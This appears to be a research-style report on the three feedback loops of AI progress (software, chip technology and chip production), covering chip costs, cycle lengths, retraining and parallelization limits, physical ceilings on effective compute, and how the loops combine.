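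Changes in profit margins can affect chip prices much more than changes in production costs. According to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, Nvidia's gross margin on the chip is about 80%, which implies a price of around $32,000. If competition cut that margin to 60%, the price would fall to around $16,000 and computation per dollar would double, but the number of chips would not increase unless the lower price led to more production. If Nvidia instead halved its production cost and kept the same dollar profit per chip, the price would fall only about 10%.

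Average performance per dollar also depends on who buys the chips. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners for chips it designed itself, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. If Google bought a larger share of the world's chips, the average would rise even if no chip improved.

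Learning by doing causes a deeper confusion between the production and technology loops. Workers and engineers find small savings as they gain experience, so the cost of each chip falls as the total number ever made rises. If the cost falls 15% each time that total doubles, and the number of chips made grows 1.8-fold a year, experience alone would raise computation per dollar by about 15% a year, provided buyers got the savings. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a third of the 49% annual growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

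Crediting all 49% to research would overestimate the chip-technology loop and underestimate production's contribution. It is just as easy to credit production with savings that came from research. If research makes chips cheaper, customers buy more of them, so costs fall as total output rises even if manufacturers have learned nothing from making more chips. When research and production both grow steadily, price data alone can't show how much each contributed. Factory records could help, especially from periods when output changed sharply but the design and equipment stayed the same.

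### Chip production in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the AI chips sold up to about the start of 2026 had a total computing power of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures each chip's performance relative to Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI estimates that this total roughly tripled in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, or about an eighth of that earlier total.

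These figures count deliveries, so some of the chips may not yet be installed in a data centre. The latest sales trend also doesn't include Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter ending in July, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant and may just reflect the gap between chip generations.

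More of the growth in compute seems to come from making more chips than from making better ones. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that the stock of compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, with 1.65-fold from producing more chips and 1.35-fold from better ones. The stock grew faster than that in 2025, but the split in Epoch AI's data is similar.

Investment is still rising. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, 56% more than a year earlier in constant dollars. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that, by June 2026, the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. If it does, these companies will have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors to keep spending at that pace. Much of their cash also comes from advertising, shopping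 and older software, so their spending is poor evidence that AI revenue already pays for its own growth.

Memory's share of component costs for AI chips rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Total component spending rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $20 billion of that increase to high-bandwidth memory. Memory's higher share doesn't prove there is a shortage, because newer chips use more memory. A B200 has 192 gigabytes, compared with 80 in an H100, so the memory for a million H100s is enough for about 417,000 B200s. When memory is scarce, switching to better chips can therefore reduce the number that can be made. In November 2026, Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply.

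The share of fab work that machines already do is hard to quantify. In a modern fab, overhead carriers move wafers between machines that process them with little human handling, while technicians maintain the equipment and engineers investigate faults. This automation long predates current AI. Building a fab is much less automated, because crews still put up the buildings and install most of the pipes, wiring and machines by hand. A company that wants another fab therefore has to find workers to build it.

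## How long does each loop take to complete, and does the delay limit acceleration?

Fine-tuning a model can take days, while building a new fab takes years. Ord calls this delay the generation time, meaning how long a loop takes to turn one improvement in AI into the next. He borrows the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. A long generation time slows a loop down, and Ord shows that it also restricts the kind of growth the loop can produce.

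### The delays, and how they have held up

Forethought estimated the delays in March 2025. The last column compares its estimates with other evidence, most of it newer.

| Loop | What takes the time | Estimate from 2025 | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Fine-tuning and other work after the main training run | Days to months | OpenAI's releases in mid-2026 were about two months apart |
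| Software | Training a new frontier model | About 3 months | 3 months or more |
| Chip technology | Bringing new technology into fabs, then making a stock of chips | Months, then many more months | More than a year and a half between Nvidia generations |
| Chip production | Building a fab | Years | About 2.7 and 3.5 years for two TSMC fabs |

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues gave a figure of three months or more for training runs, based on a July 2025 analysis by Epoch AI. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs had been getting about 40% longer every year since 2020, so three months may now be too low.

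Releases have still become more frequent. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) put the gap between frontier models at one to two years. OpenAI was writing about GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and published the system card for GPT-6 Astra that September. The software loop could still take longer than two months, because a developer can work on several models at once and a new version may be an older model with more post-training.

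Nvidia's GB200 was already earning billions of dollars in the last quarter of 2024, but Nvidia had recorded no sales of the next generation, Rubin, by July 2026. Deeper changes to manufacturing take much longer. Ord gives the example of designing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, a loop that takes decades.

TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in April 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Its first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes older kinds of chip, took from April 2022 to December 2024 to reach the same stage.

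These delays may grow with project size. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a best guess that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI's stock of compute is worth over $15 billion and is growing about 2.2-fold a year. It would reach a trillion dollars around 2030 if that trend continued, but around 2035 with the longer lead times.

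### Gain per cycle and gain per year

A loop can improve AI enormously with each cycle and still be slow. The table below shows three made-up loops, and its last two columns include only completed cycles.

| Loop | Gain per cycle | Length of cycle | Average gain per year | Total after 1 year | Total after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1.5-fold | 3 months | 5.1-fold | 5.1-fold | 657-fold |
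| Chip technology | 3-fold | 18 months | 2.1-fold | none | 9-fold |
| Chip production | 8-fold | 4 years | 1.7-fold | none | 8-fold |

Although chip production gains the most per cycle, it gains the least per year. Its output would have to grow 657-fold every four years to match software's yearly gain. Neither chip technology nor chip production delivers any gain in the first year, a delay that the yearly averages don't show.

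Halving the length of a cycle has the same effect on growth as squaring the gain per cycle. If robots could build these fabs in two years instead of four, and each cycle still raised output 8-fold, production would grow 64-fold every four years. A company that wants faster growth may therefore do better to shorten construction than to plan bigger fabs.

### Why a fixed cycle rules out a singularity

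The growth equations from earlier sections assume instant feedback. In them, as soon as software improves, all the AI researchers get better and make their next discovery sooner. This assumption introduces little error while each doubling takes much longer than a training run.

Equations that ignore the time it takes to train a new model become unreliable once software doubles quickly. Chan and colleagues use such an equation to calculate that software progress could become ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation, if r stayed at the levels found in historical data and no other bottleneck emerged. Software would then double about every two weeks, although training a new model now takes three months. Extending their calculation gives infinitely efficient software less than two months later, before a three-month training run could finish.

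Ord replaces the continuous equation with one that moves in steps. Suppose a technology's level increases in each cycle by the square of its current value. Starting from 1, it rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five cycles, about 3.3 million. If each cycle lasts three months, this takes 15 months. The continuous version reaches infinity after three months, when the stepwise version has only doubled.

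If each cycle takes a fixed time, a larger gain per cycle can't produce a singularity, meaning infinite growth in a finite time. Only a finite number of cycles fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite. The same is true if cycles get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. Growth can still be faster than any exponential in both cases.

To reach a singularity, a loop has to complete infinitely many cycles in a finite time, so the cycle times have to shrink towards zero fast enough. If the first cycle takes three months and each one takes 10% less time than the last, all the cycles together take 30 months. But if the cycle times shrink like the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 from Ord's earlier example, their sum grows without limit and there is no singularity.

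Ord calls the requirement that the cycle lengths add up to a finite total the Zeno condition. His theorem has only one other requirement, that the technology's gains add up without limit, and mathematically a gain of one unit per cycle is enough to meet it. Nearly all the difficulty is in shortening the cycles, and even an enormous gain per cycle can't make up for cycles that shrink too slowly.

In a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years. For this to happen, chip companies would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation in months, then in days, and eventually in less than a second.

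A falling doubling time does not necessarily mean that cycles are getting shorter. In the example with squares, the average doubling time falls from three months in the first cycle to about eight days in the fifth, although every cycle takes three months. Someone who tracked only the doubling time might expect a singularity. Ord suggests that governments could require frontier laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

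### How short could the cycles get?

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. The fastest loops, such as an AI agent rewriting its own scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and instructions), already take only seconds. But the scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and he expects the gains from rewriting it to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

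Of the three loops, the software loop could shorten its main delay, the training run, the most. Developers can shorten a run by using more efficient algorithms, using more chips, or relying more on post-training. So far they have lengthened their runs, but faster progress would give them a reason to stop lengthening them.

Epoch AI's nine-month limit on worthwhile training runs would also fall, because it depends on how much a developer gains by waiting for better algorithms and chips. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. In the simplest version of the calculation, the longest worthwhile run is one year divided by the combined continuous growth rate, or 8.6 months. If algorithms improved three times as fast, the limit would be 3.3 months, and if they improved ten times as fast, it would be about one month. A developer whose software was improving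 very quickly would therefore have good reason to limit training runs to weeks, even though runs have been getting longer.

In the chip technology loop, AI could shorten design work and favour designs that existing production lines can make. Manufacturing would be harder to speed up because a wafer goes through hundreds of steps in order, which takes weeks or months even if nothing goes wrong. More equipment lets a fab process more wafers at once, but each wafer still has to go through every step.

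Construction time could be shortened more, since robots could work around the clock and factories could make large sections of a fab in advance. But crews have to finish the building before they can install and test the machines, and the machines may take a long time to make. If Epoch AI is right about lead times, production would have to overcome longer delays as projects get bigger.

Growth can be extremely fast even if cycles have a minimum length. If a software cycle starts at three months, gets 10% shorter each time until it reaches one week, and always improves software 1.5-fold, it reaches one week after a little over two years. Software is then about 20,000 times as efficient as at the start. Growth is only exponential from then on, but 1.5-fold a week compounds to more than a billion-fold a year. Diminishing returns would almost certainly end such growth within that year.

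Ord considers a milder version of this pattern plausible. Progress is exponential at first, at a rate set by the speed of human research, and the growth rate rises as AI shortens the cycle. Once the cycle can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then slows as the technology approaches a ceiling. The growth rate rises only during the transition between the two exponentials, but most of the danger could come from the fast growth that follows.

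### Does retraining block a software explosion?

If every generation of AI needs a new training run, better algorithms can't immediately produce better AI researchers. In a rough Forethought research note on retraining, Davidson argues that this delay would slow a software explosion but not prevent it.

His first analysis estimates how many times software has to double before the pace of software progress doubles. His median estimate is about five, and a lower number would mean faster acceleration. He treats each generation as research followed by retraining, so both have to become twice as fast for the cycle to take half as long. Five doublings of software make the research twice as fast. The developer uses a sixth to halve the training time, by training an equally capable model with half the computation.

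The pace therefore doubles after six doublings of software instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer. With the exponents used earlier for r = 1.2, it would take eleven doublings instead of ten. Retraining matters much more in an extreme scenario where one doubling would have been enough, because two are then needed. The analysis is pessimistic because it ignores the work researchers can do while a model trains. It also makes the optimistic assumption that halving the computation halves the training time, which may not hold if much of the run has to happen one step after another.

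Davidson's second analysis is a spreadsheet model in which full automation arrives suddenly and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table shows how many months software takes to reach infinity.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
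| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first run takes 100 days, and about twice as long if it takes 30 days. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs become shorter before it begins, or developers get large gains without retraining.

The two analyses differ because the first assumes that developers shorten training runs gradually as research speeds up, while the spreadsheet starts with fast research and a long run. If automation comes gradually, the 30-day column is probably the better guide, because a month is about the longest worthwhile run at ten times the usual rate of software progress.

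The spreadsheet may understate how much retraining slows progress, though, because its developer can keep training the existing model instead of starting from scratch each time. On the other hand, part of the slowdown comes from giving research only half the computation in the version with retraining, compared with all of it in the version without. The spreadsheet also has no minimum training time. With one, software would never reach infinity, so the months in the table are useful only for comparing speeds.

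Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would hold back progress. Post-training can improve the same model repeatedly, and more efficient training can produce a given level of ability sooner, but they don't know how far either approach can go.

### Research that can't happen all at once

Even if retraining were instant, some research would have to wait for the results of other research. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that standard growth models leave out this limit.

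The Jones equation accounts for duplicated work with λ, but it applies the same penalty however many researchers there are. In this model, a large enough workforce could therefore make progress arbitrarily fast.

Trammell finds this implausible. He imagines trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could do that in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, and in his model useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing up and combining their work.

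Chan and colleagues estimate that a single frontier developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least two million top human researchers, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models. Frontier companies now employ thousands. If a laboratory's tools could coordinate only 100,000 AI researchers, the rest would add nothing until the tools improved.

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research can't all happen at once. First, some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at the same time, but each experiment finishes sooner only with faster chips or some other technological advance. Second, researchers need to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find.

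AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and read one another's records without years of training. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time increase in how many can work together. But copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. In his example, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

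Growth after that jump depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it improves at least as quickly as research effort grows, the standard result holds, and a loop that would have exploded still does. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

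The Jones equation gives a rough idea of how demanding this is. Suppose the number of researchers who can usefully work together doubles s times each time software doubles. If s is below 1, this number eventually limits progress, and the loop accelerates only if r × s is above 1. At r = 1.2, s must be above 0.83, while at r = 3 it must only be above 0.33. A loop with r barely above 1 passes the usual test but could easily fail this one.

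Nobody has a good estimate of s. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, and he still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. To measure the limit, he suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, and the same amount of time to work on it. Researchers could see at what group size the agents begin to duplicate work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

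Delay probably limits acceleration more in chip technology than in software. A software lab can run many small experiments in hours or days, and only its largest runs take months. When the first samples of a chip reveal a fault, its designers have to correct the design and wait for the fab to make more. Process engineers may not learn whether an early manufacturing step worked until the wafer has gone through many later ones, and a new lithography machine has to be running in a fab before anyone knows how well it makes chips. A million AI engineers could plan each test better and try more variants at once, but they would still have to wait for the results.

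Trammell's limit mostly doesn't apply to chip production, because a second crew can build a second fab by repeating what the first crew did. More crews can therefore build more fabs at once, but they don't shorten the three years each fab takes.

### Could effective compute double every day?

Forethought suggests that, at the theoretical maximum, effective compute might double about once a day. At that rate, it would grow about 1,000-fold in ten days, compared with about three years at the recent rate of 10-fold a year. Forethought says that regulation, other human bottlenecks or physical limits could keep progress well below this maximum.

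For software, the argument is that developers could test and adopt some post-training improvements within a day. Epoch AI has estimated that selected improvements had the same effect as using 5 to 30 times more compute. But a 30-fold gain is about five doublings, so a developer would need another improvement that good every five days to sustain one doubling a day. Forethought accepts that such improvements would eventually run out, and the time needed to train new models would then limit how fast software improves.

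Forethought sees no obvious reason why chip technology couldn't improve as quickly as software if factories could make chips in a day. This isn't positive evidence that it could, and the argument leaves out the time needed to develop and test a new manufacturing process.

For chip production, Forethought points to fruit flies, whose populations can double in days. Each new fly has a brain, so biology can already double a stock of computing power that quickly. Forethought adds that evolution probably didn't find the fastest way to do this, and machines designed for rapid copying might be faster.

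The comparison with flies is weak evidence about chips. As Forethought acknowledges, a fly's brain can't run many different kinds of software, and flexible computing hardware may take longer to make. Flies also feed on sugars and yeast that other organisms have made, whereas robots would have to produce refined metals, pure chemicals and electricity themselves.

A fly population can double in days partly because each female lays hundreds of eggs. If a generation takes two weeks and multiplies the population 100-fold, the average doubling time is about two days. A robot-run supply chain that needed a month to copy itself would have to make about a billion copies in that month to average one doubling a day.

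## How much improvement is left in each loop before physical limits?

Effective compute could not double every day for long. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that the three loops together could raise effective compute by about 24 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) using the energy available on Earth. That is about 80 doublings, so effective compute would reach the limit in under three months if it doubled daily. At the recent pace of 10-fold a year, reaching the limit would take about 24 years.

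| Loop | Room for improvement, in orders of magnitude | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 | How much an AI can learn from a fixed amount of computation |
| Chip technology | 6, including 2 with today's kind of chip | The energy that each operation needs |
| Chip production | 5 on Earth, plus 9 with the sun's full output | The energy supply |

The authors describe the work as a rough research note, and they again leave out human obstacles.

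### Software, with the brain as a yardstick

Nobody knows what the best possible learning algorithm would be, so the software estimate starts from the human brain. Suppose the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and a person learns for 30 years, or about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds. Lifetime learning then takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Davidson and colleagues assume a future AI model trained with 10<sup>29</sup> operations, which would be as big a jump from GPT-4 as GPT-4 was from GPT-2. If each of the model's operations is as useful as one of the brain's, the model needs 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does, so software has at least 5 orders of magnitude of improvement left.

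Both numbers are uncertain. If the brain does 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, the gap is 3 orders of magnitude, and if it does 10<sup>13</sup>, the gap is 7. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10<sup>28</sup> operations to train, which makes the gap 4. If that training run turns out to be smaller, more of the possible software improvement will already have happened.

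The brain isn't the limit either. Davidson and Houlden list several ways in which an AI could learn more efficiently than a person.

| Source of the gain | Possible gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more training for a network of a given size | roughly 10- to 100,000-fold |
| Focused learning all day instead of a few hours | 3- to 10-fold |
| Better learning material | 3- to 300-fold |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3- to 100-fold |
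| Combining the best of the variation between people | 3- to 10-fold |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3- to 30-fold |
| Sharing knowledge directly instead of through language | 3- to 10-fold |

Multiplied together, these gains come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. (The first row is approximate because it is that total divided by the other six rows.) Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected that some of the gains overlap, so they lowered the top of the range to 10.

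That cut probably explains why the published totals differ. *How Far Can AI Progress* puts the room above the brain at 4 to 12 orders of magnitude. Adding the midpoint, 8, to the 5 below the brain gives 13. A month later, Forethought's paper on the three types of intelligence explosion added 7 instead, the midpoint of 4 to 10, and got 12. Davidson and Houlden's own simulation uses 11 because it starts from the smaller training run.

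The difference between 11 and 13 is negligible compared with the uncertainty in the table. Davidson and Houlden's figures come from interviews in which Davidson asked people to guess how large each gain might be. He calls the results "especially speculative" and accepts that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in the simulation.

### Is the brain undertrained?

The largest item in the table depends on Chinchilla scaling, named after a language model trained by DeepMind. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that a developer with a fixed amount of computation gets the best results by increasing the model's size and its training data in proportion, at about 20 words or word fragments per parameter. By that standard, the human brain is far too big for the amount it learns from, since it has something like 10<sup>14</sup> synapses but only about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds of experience.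 The same computation would achieve more in a much smaller brain that learned for much longer.

Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode from November, takes this reasoning to its extreme and concludes that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, doubts the estimate, but the arithmetic is consistent. A honeybee has about a million neurons, roughly 1/86,000 as many as a person, so it could learn for about 2.6 million years using the same total computation as a person.

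There are good reasons to share his doubt. The Chinchilla rule describes language models that learn to predict text, whose ratios of training data to model size are far from the brain's. It doesn't show that a network as small as a honeybee's brain could hold a scientist's knowledge, or where a million years of useful experience would come from.

Dropping this item would lower the ceiling only from 13 orders of magnitude to 11, because the other six still come to between 3 and 9, with a midpoint of 6. But those six are also guesses, and nobody has tested any of them at close to this scale.

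### What 13 orders of magnitude would mean

Davidson and Houlden estimate that, for a training run of the same size, the best possible software would produce a model that today's methods could match only with 10<sup>13</sup> times the computation. They think the limits could be much closer when software is used to train the same model with less computation. A 10<sup>13</sup>-fold reduction would shrink a training run of 10<sup>29</sup> operations to 10<sup>16</sup>, about ten seconds' work for a single H100, and nobody believes that this is possible.

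This makes the estimate hard to check against history, because researchers usually measure how much less compute is needed to reach a fixed level of ability. By that measure, Epoch AI found that efficiency at GPT-2's level had improved by 2 orders of magnitude in three years, and it found no example of a much larger gain over any period. Davidson and Houlden count this as a reason for scepticism. It is a fairly weak one, since efficiency gains run out soonest when ability is held at the level of a small model.

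### Landauer's limit

Physics limits how efficiently chips can erase information. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases at least k<sub>B</sub>T ln 2 of heat, where k<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Erasure puts a device that could have been in either of two states into a single state, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much disorder as the device loses. At room temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit, so one joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures.

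The number of operations per joule depends on how many bits each operation erases. A chip that multiplies two 8-bit numbers starts with 16 bits and keeps an 8-bit answer, so it erases at least 8 bits. Davidson and colleagues round this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per joule. They assume today's chips perform about 10<sup>13</sup>. The limit is 3 million times higher, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, which they round down to 6.

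Real chips probably can't get that close. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that storing a bit reliably is likely to take 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum, because thermal noise would otherwise corrupt it. If every erasure took that much energy, the room for improvement would fall to between 4.5 and 5.5 orders of magnitude. Current circuits also waste energy whenever a transistor switches, so each operation releases far more heat than erasing ten bits would.

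### The room in today's kind of chip

Ho and colleagues estimate a separate limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current processors. They add the energy needed to switch the transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them. For a 4-bit operation, they assume 30 to 3,000 switches, each using between 3 × 10<sup>−20</sup> and 10<sup>−18</sup> joules. The wires' energy depends on their length, their capacitance and the square of the voltage. In the middle of the ranges, the wires use about four times as much energy as the transistors, so improving only the transistors would leave most of the energy use in place.

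Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> 4-bit operations per joule. Energy use rises roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses about 16 times as much energy, and the limit for 16-bit operations is 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> per joule. An H100 performs 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> per joule, so efficiency could improve 207-fold, which is the source of Forethought's 2 orders of magnitude. The range within one standard deviation is about 40-fold to 1,000-fold. Ho and colleagues cite a recent doubling time of 2.7 years for energy efficiency, and at that rate a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years. Chips newer than the H100 have already achieved part of this improvement.

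Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* finds a nearer limit, but for the speed of a single chip. In its model, transistor size and the number of cores account for nearly all the progress across 1,948 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. The model assumes that transistors can't shrink below about 0.7 nanometres and that each core needs a minimum number of them. On these assumptions, performance levels off between 2027 and 2035, at 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at 32-bit precision.

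The H100 already does about 7 × 10<sup>13</sup> of these, which would leave room for only a 1.5- to 15-fold improvement. However, the model excludes tensor cores, the specialised circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI. With them, an H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations a second. The model also excludes chips with stacked layers of transistors. It is therefore decent evidence that shrinking transistors will stop helping by the mid-2030s, but much weaker evidence that AI chips will stop improving then.

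### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information. An AND gate destroys information because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. A reversible computer would keep enough information to work backwards from every result to its inputs. It could then undo its intermediate steps instead of erasing their results, and recover most of the energy in its circuits instead of losing it as heat.

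In principle, a reversible computer has no fixed minimum energy per operation, but it needs extra circuitry and saves energy only if its circuits switch slowly, so it would take more chips to do the same work in the same time. Ho and colleagues leave reversible designs out of their estimate because they would require a substantial redesign of current hardware. Davidson and colleagues mention the possibility without giving it a number, which seems right. Reversible designs make the ceiling of 6.5 orders of magnitude less certain, but nobody can yet say how far beyond it chips could improve.

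### Energy for more chips

Energy supply limits chip production, because every chip needs power. In early 2025, Davidson and colleagues estimated that data centres used 1% to 1.5% of the world's electricity and that AI accounted for 10% to 20% of that, or 0.1% to 0.3% of the total. They suppose that AI's share could rise 100-fold, to between 10% and 30%, and that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy capture 3,000-fold. Together, these changes would increase the energy available to AI 300,000-fold, or about 5.5 orders of magnitude, which they round down to 5.

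AI's share has grown since then. Epoch AI counted 15 million H100-equivalents up to the start of 2026. At 700 watts each, plus 40% for cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 15 gigawatts if they ran constantly, or about 0.4% of the world's average electricity use of about 3,400 gigawatts. This estimate is probably a little high for that date, since newer chips need less power for the same work and few chips run all the time. But sales have kept growing quickly, and a share between 0.5% and 1% is plausible for late 2026.

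If AI's share is already 1%, it could rise only 10- to 30-fold before reaching Forethought's range of 10% to 30%. The room for growth on Earth would then be 30,000- to 90,000-fold, or 4.5 to 5 orders of magnitude. The published figure of 5 still holds up because its rounding already allowed for most of this reduction. The room is smaller because AI has used some of it, while the ceiling is unchanged. The 30% figure is a judgement about how much energy a society would give up to AI, not a physical limit.

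The 3,000-fold increase in energy is very ambitious. If solar panels covered all the world's land and converted a quarter of the light, they would supply about 7,000 terawatts, roughly 2,000 times today's electricity use but only about 350 times today's total energy use. Even using the 350-fold figure would lower the ceiling by only one order of magnitude. At 3,000 times today's electricity supply, 10% to 30% of it would power 200 to 500 H100s per person, so materials or land might run short first.

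The remaining 9 orders of magnitude come from the sun. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so collectors in space could in principle capture about a billion times as much energy as is available on the ground.

### Why the ceilings add up

Effective compute is the product of software efficiency, operations per joule (chip technology) and joules per second (chip production), so the orders of magnitude left in each loop add up. Software alone allows 13 orders of magnitude of improvement, and chip technology brings the total to 19. Chip production raises it to 24 if limited to Earth, or to 33 if it can use the sun's full output. Forethought starts from 12 for software in the later paper, which makes every total one lower.

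Adding the exponents assumes that the best software runs equally well on the best hardware. An algorithm that needs fast, precise arithmetic might gain little from slow reversible chips or 4-bit chips. The sum could also count some gains twice. Switching from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic cuts energy use about 16-fold, but only works if the software can run at the lower precision, so the saving could be counted under both software and chip technology. Adding the exponents also assumes that training runs grow with the world's stock of AI chips, because the software figure applies to training a single model and the production figure applies to the whole stock.

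The uncertainty is also uneven across the three loops. The software estimate runs from 9 to 17, a range wider than all the room left in chip technology. Even with the low software estimate of 9, adding 2.3 for chips that still use CMOS and 4.5 for production gives a total of about 16, equal to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

Forethought measures the ceilings in capability jumps the size of those from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Software would allow about four more such jumps, chip technology two, and production two on Earth or five with all the sun's energy. These estimates assume that capability will keep rising with effective compute as it has recently, even far beyond the range of existing data.

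### Energy limits and cost limits

Ho and colleagues calculate that the electricity to run a $30,000 H100 for five years would cost about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A version that used no electricity would therefore reduce the total cost by only 9%, whereas getting the chip for free would reduce it by about 91%.

If chips were free and as energy-efficient as CMOS allows, a dollar would buy about 2,200 times as much computation as it does with an H100, at the same price of electricity. That is a gain of 3.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.3 for energy efficiency alone. But if efficiency reached its limit and chips still cost as much for their speed as they do now, a dollar would buy only about 10% more computation. The limit on energy efficiency is therefore useful for estimating how much computation the world's energy could support, but is a poor guide to what that computation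 would cost.

### Where acceleration ends

In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, and progress stops accelerating. With 11 orders of magnitude of room for improvement, progress would accelerate over about the first 1.8 and slow down over the other 9.2.

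The slowdown is gentle at first. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, each doubling takes 2<sup>0.3(1/r − 1)</sup> times as long as the one before. Halfway to the ceiling, r is 0.6 and each doubling takes 15% longer. Nine-tenths of the way there, r is 0.12 and each takes 4.6 times as long, so progress would nearly stop well short of the ceiling. They acknowledge that r might fall faster or more slowly.

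Under their rule, the initial value of r matters much more than the exact height of the ceiling. Raising the software ceiling from 11 to 13 orders of magnitude would prolong the acceleration by only about 0.3 orders of magnitude, while raising the initial r from 1.2 to 2 would prolong it by 3.7. With an r of 4 and room for 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement, chip technology would accelerate for about 4.9 orders of magnitude, or about 1.7 if no successor to CMOS arrived.

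## How do formal models separate and combine the loops?

Each loop has its own returns and upper limit, but all three would draw on the same AI workforce. Better software and better chips both let developers run more AI researchers, who can then work on either. Two loops that are each too weak to accelerate alone could therefore accelerate together, and a model of only one loop would not show this.

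### Adding the returns

In their March 2025 note on whether AI progress will accelerate, Davidson and colleagues add up the r values of the loops that are running. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates. Suppose that doubling the cumulative research effort in both fields doubles software 0.7 times and chip technology 0.6 times. Effective compute is the product of the two, so it doubles 1.3 times. The supply of AI researchers then grows by more than the research effort that produced the gain, so the next doubling comes sooner. With only one of these loops running, progress would slow down.

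The rule assumes that AI does all the research in both fields, and it leaves out the time new chips take to reach data centres. Thomas Houlden presented it in a December 2024 talk on his joint work with Davidson, Halperin and Korinek, which became their 2026 working paper.

The table shows the note's probabilities of acceleration, which again leave out human obstacles. The last column is a simple calculation for comparison.

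| Loops running | Authors' probability that progress accelerates | Chance that at least one loop is strong enough alone, if the loops are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | 65% | 65% |
| Chip production | 80% | 80% |
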